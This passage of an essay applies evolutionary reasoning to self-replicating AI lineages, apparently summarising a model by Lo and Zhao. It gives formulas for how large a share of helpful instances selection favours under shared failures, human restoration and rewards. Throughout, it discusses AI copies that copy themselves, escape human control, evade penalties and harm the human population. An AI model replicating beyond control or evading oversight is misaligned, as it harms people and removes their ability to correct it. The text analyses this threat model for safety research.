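| Pests and resistant bacteria | Self-copying agents with heritable differences that people try to remove | Nobody has reported such a population outside a test |
| Computer viruses | Agents that spread as exact copies | Agents need larger machines, but they can plan |
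| Firms and their products | AI services that compete for customers | Firms copy one another's features and don't ordinarily reproduce |

A model can move from one row to another. If a company publishes a model it has bred to be obedient, and someone builds it into an agent that copies itself, the model becomes like a stray dog. A commenter on Boudry's essay pointed out that feral dogs still differ from wolves, since they keep many traits people bred into their ancestors. Feral AI might likewise start out fairly docile. How long it stayed docile would depend on whether docility reduced its number of copies.

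Boudry also argues that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. But any parasite that did so probably died out with its host, so the ones biologists can study are mostly those that didn't. He mentions an exception, the large animals that human hunters wiped out. He thinks feral AI would be in a weaker position than those hunters, because it would face other AI systems that people still control.

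### When selection favours helping people

Butler thought machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on people to exist. Lo and Zhao modelled this idea and found that dependence alone isn't enough.

In Lo and Zhao's model, a lineage consists of many AI instances, each with enough computing power to run one copy of an AI model. An instance either uses all its resources to make more instances or devotes a fraction c of those resources to a service to people, such as public health. Ordinary paid work doesn't count, because instances earn their resources that way. Lo and Zhao call an instance that provides the service aligned. The heritable trait is f, the share of a lineage's instances that are aligned.

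In each generation, there is a probability p that a shared failure, such as a flaw in the weights or a power shortage, hits the whole lineage at once. Suppose for now that people restore only aligned instances, and that the lineage can't restore any itself. Each aligned instance then leaves h successors after a failure, and in a normal generation each self-directed instance leaves m. The lineage's long-run growth rate is

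p ln(f h) + (1 − p) ln(m(1 − cf))

If f is zero, the first failure destroys the lineage. If f is large, the lineage grows slowly between failures. Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives the best compromise, f = p/c, or f = 1 if p is larger than c. With a failure in 2 per cent of generations and a service that uses 10 per cent of an instance's resources, selection favours lineages in which 20 per cent of instances help people.

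In reality, people would make mistakes and AI systems might recover by themselves. Let s be the probability that people restore an aligned instance and 1 − s the probability that they restore a self-directed one. Let k be the lineage's own capacity to restore instances, as a fraction of people's capacity. The share that selection favours is then

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + k)/(2s − 1)

or zero if this is negative. With the same p and c as before, it falls quickly:

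| How accurately people target restoration (s) | AI's own capacity relative to people's (k) | Share of instances that help |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 90% | 0 | 8% |
| 85% | 0 | 0% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 100% | 25% | 0% |

So the insurance effect depends heavily on AI lineages needing people. In this example, it disappears once a lineage can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can. It also disappears if people restore aligned and self-directed instances equally often, however much the lineage needs people. Helping may make society richer and so better able to support AI, but selfish lineages benefit from that too, without helping.

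People can also reward aligned instances in normal times, with money or hardware, for example. If B is the reward as a fraction of an instance's normal output of new instances, selection favours full alignment whenever (2s − 1)B is at least c. At 90 per cent accuracy, a reward of one-eighth is enough in the example. This works even if the lineage can recover from failures by itself. But if AI systems become more productive on their own, the same human support is a smaller fraction of their output, so people would have to keep raising the reward.

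People may not do well even if some AI instances are aligned. In the model, aligned instances help the human population grow and self-directed ones harm it. If an aligned instance does as much good as a self-directed one does harm, more than half must be aligned for AI to have a net benefit. A lineage in which only 20 per cent of instances were aligned would do net harm, and the harm would increase as AI became more common relative to people.

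Lo and Zhao also show how the conditions for alignment can erode. As the AI population grows, each system gets less human help. People who check how AI systems behave bear the burden of doing so, but others share the benefit, so selection among people can favour those who don't check. Penalties for self-directed behaviour work only within a certain range, because weak ones don't discourage it and very strong ones make evasion more attractive. But as long as AI can't restore itself, a shrinking human population leaves it more vulnerable to failures, and in the model it can't drive people to extinction.

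These results follow from the assumptions, and the numbers in the example are only illustrations. Lo and Zhao note that the formula p/c also depends on what counts as a generation. They count one cycle of training and release, which takes between three months and a year, so one human generation spans 25 to 120 AI generations. Hendrycks imagines millions or billions of AI generations in a human lifetime. Over 120 generations, a trait with a 1 per cent advantage becomes only about 3.3 times as common relative to its rivals. At that pace, people would have decades to notice which traits were spreading and change what they reward.
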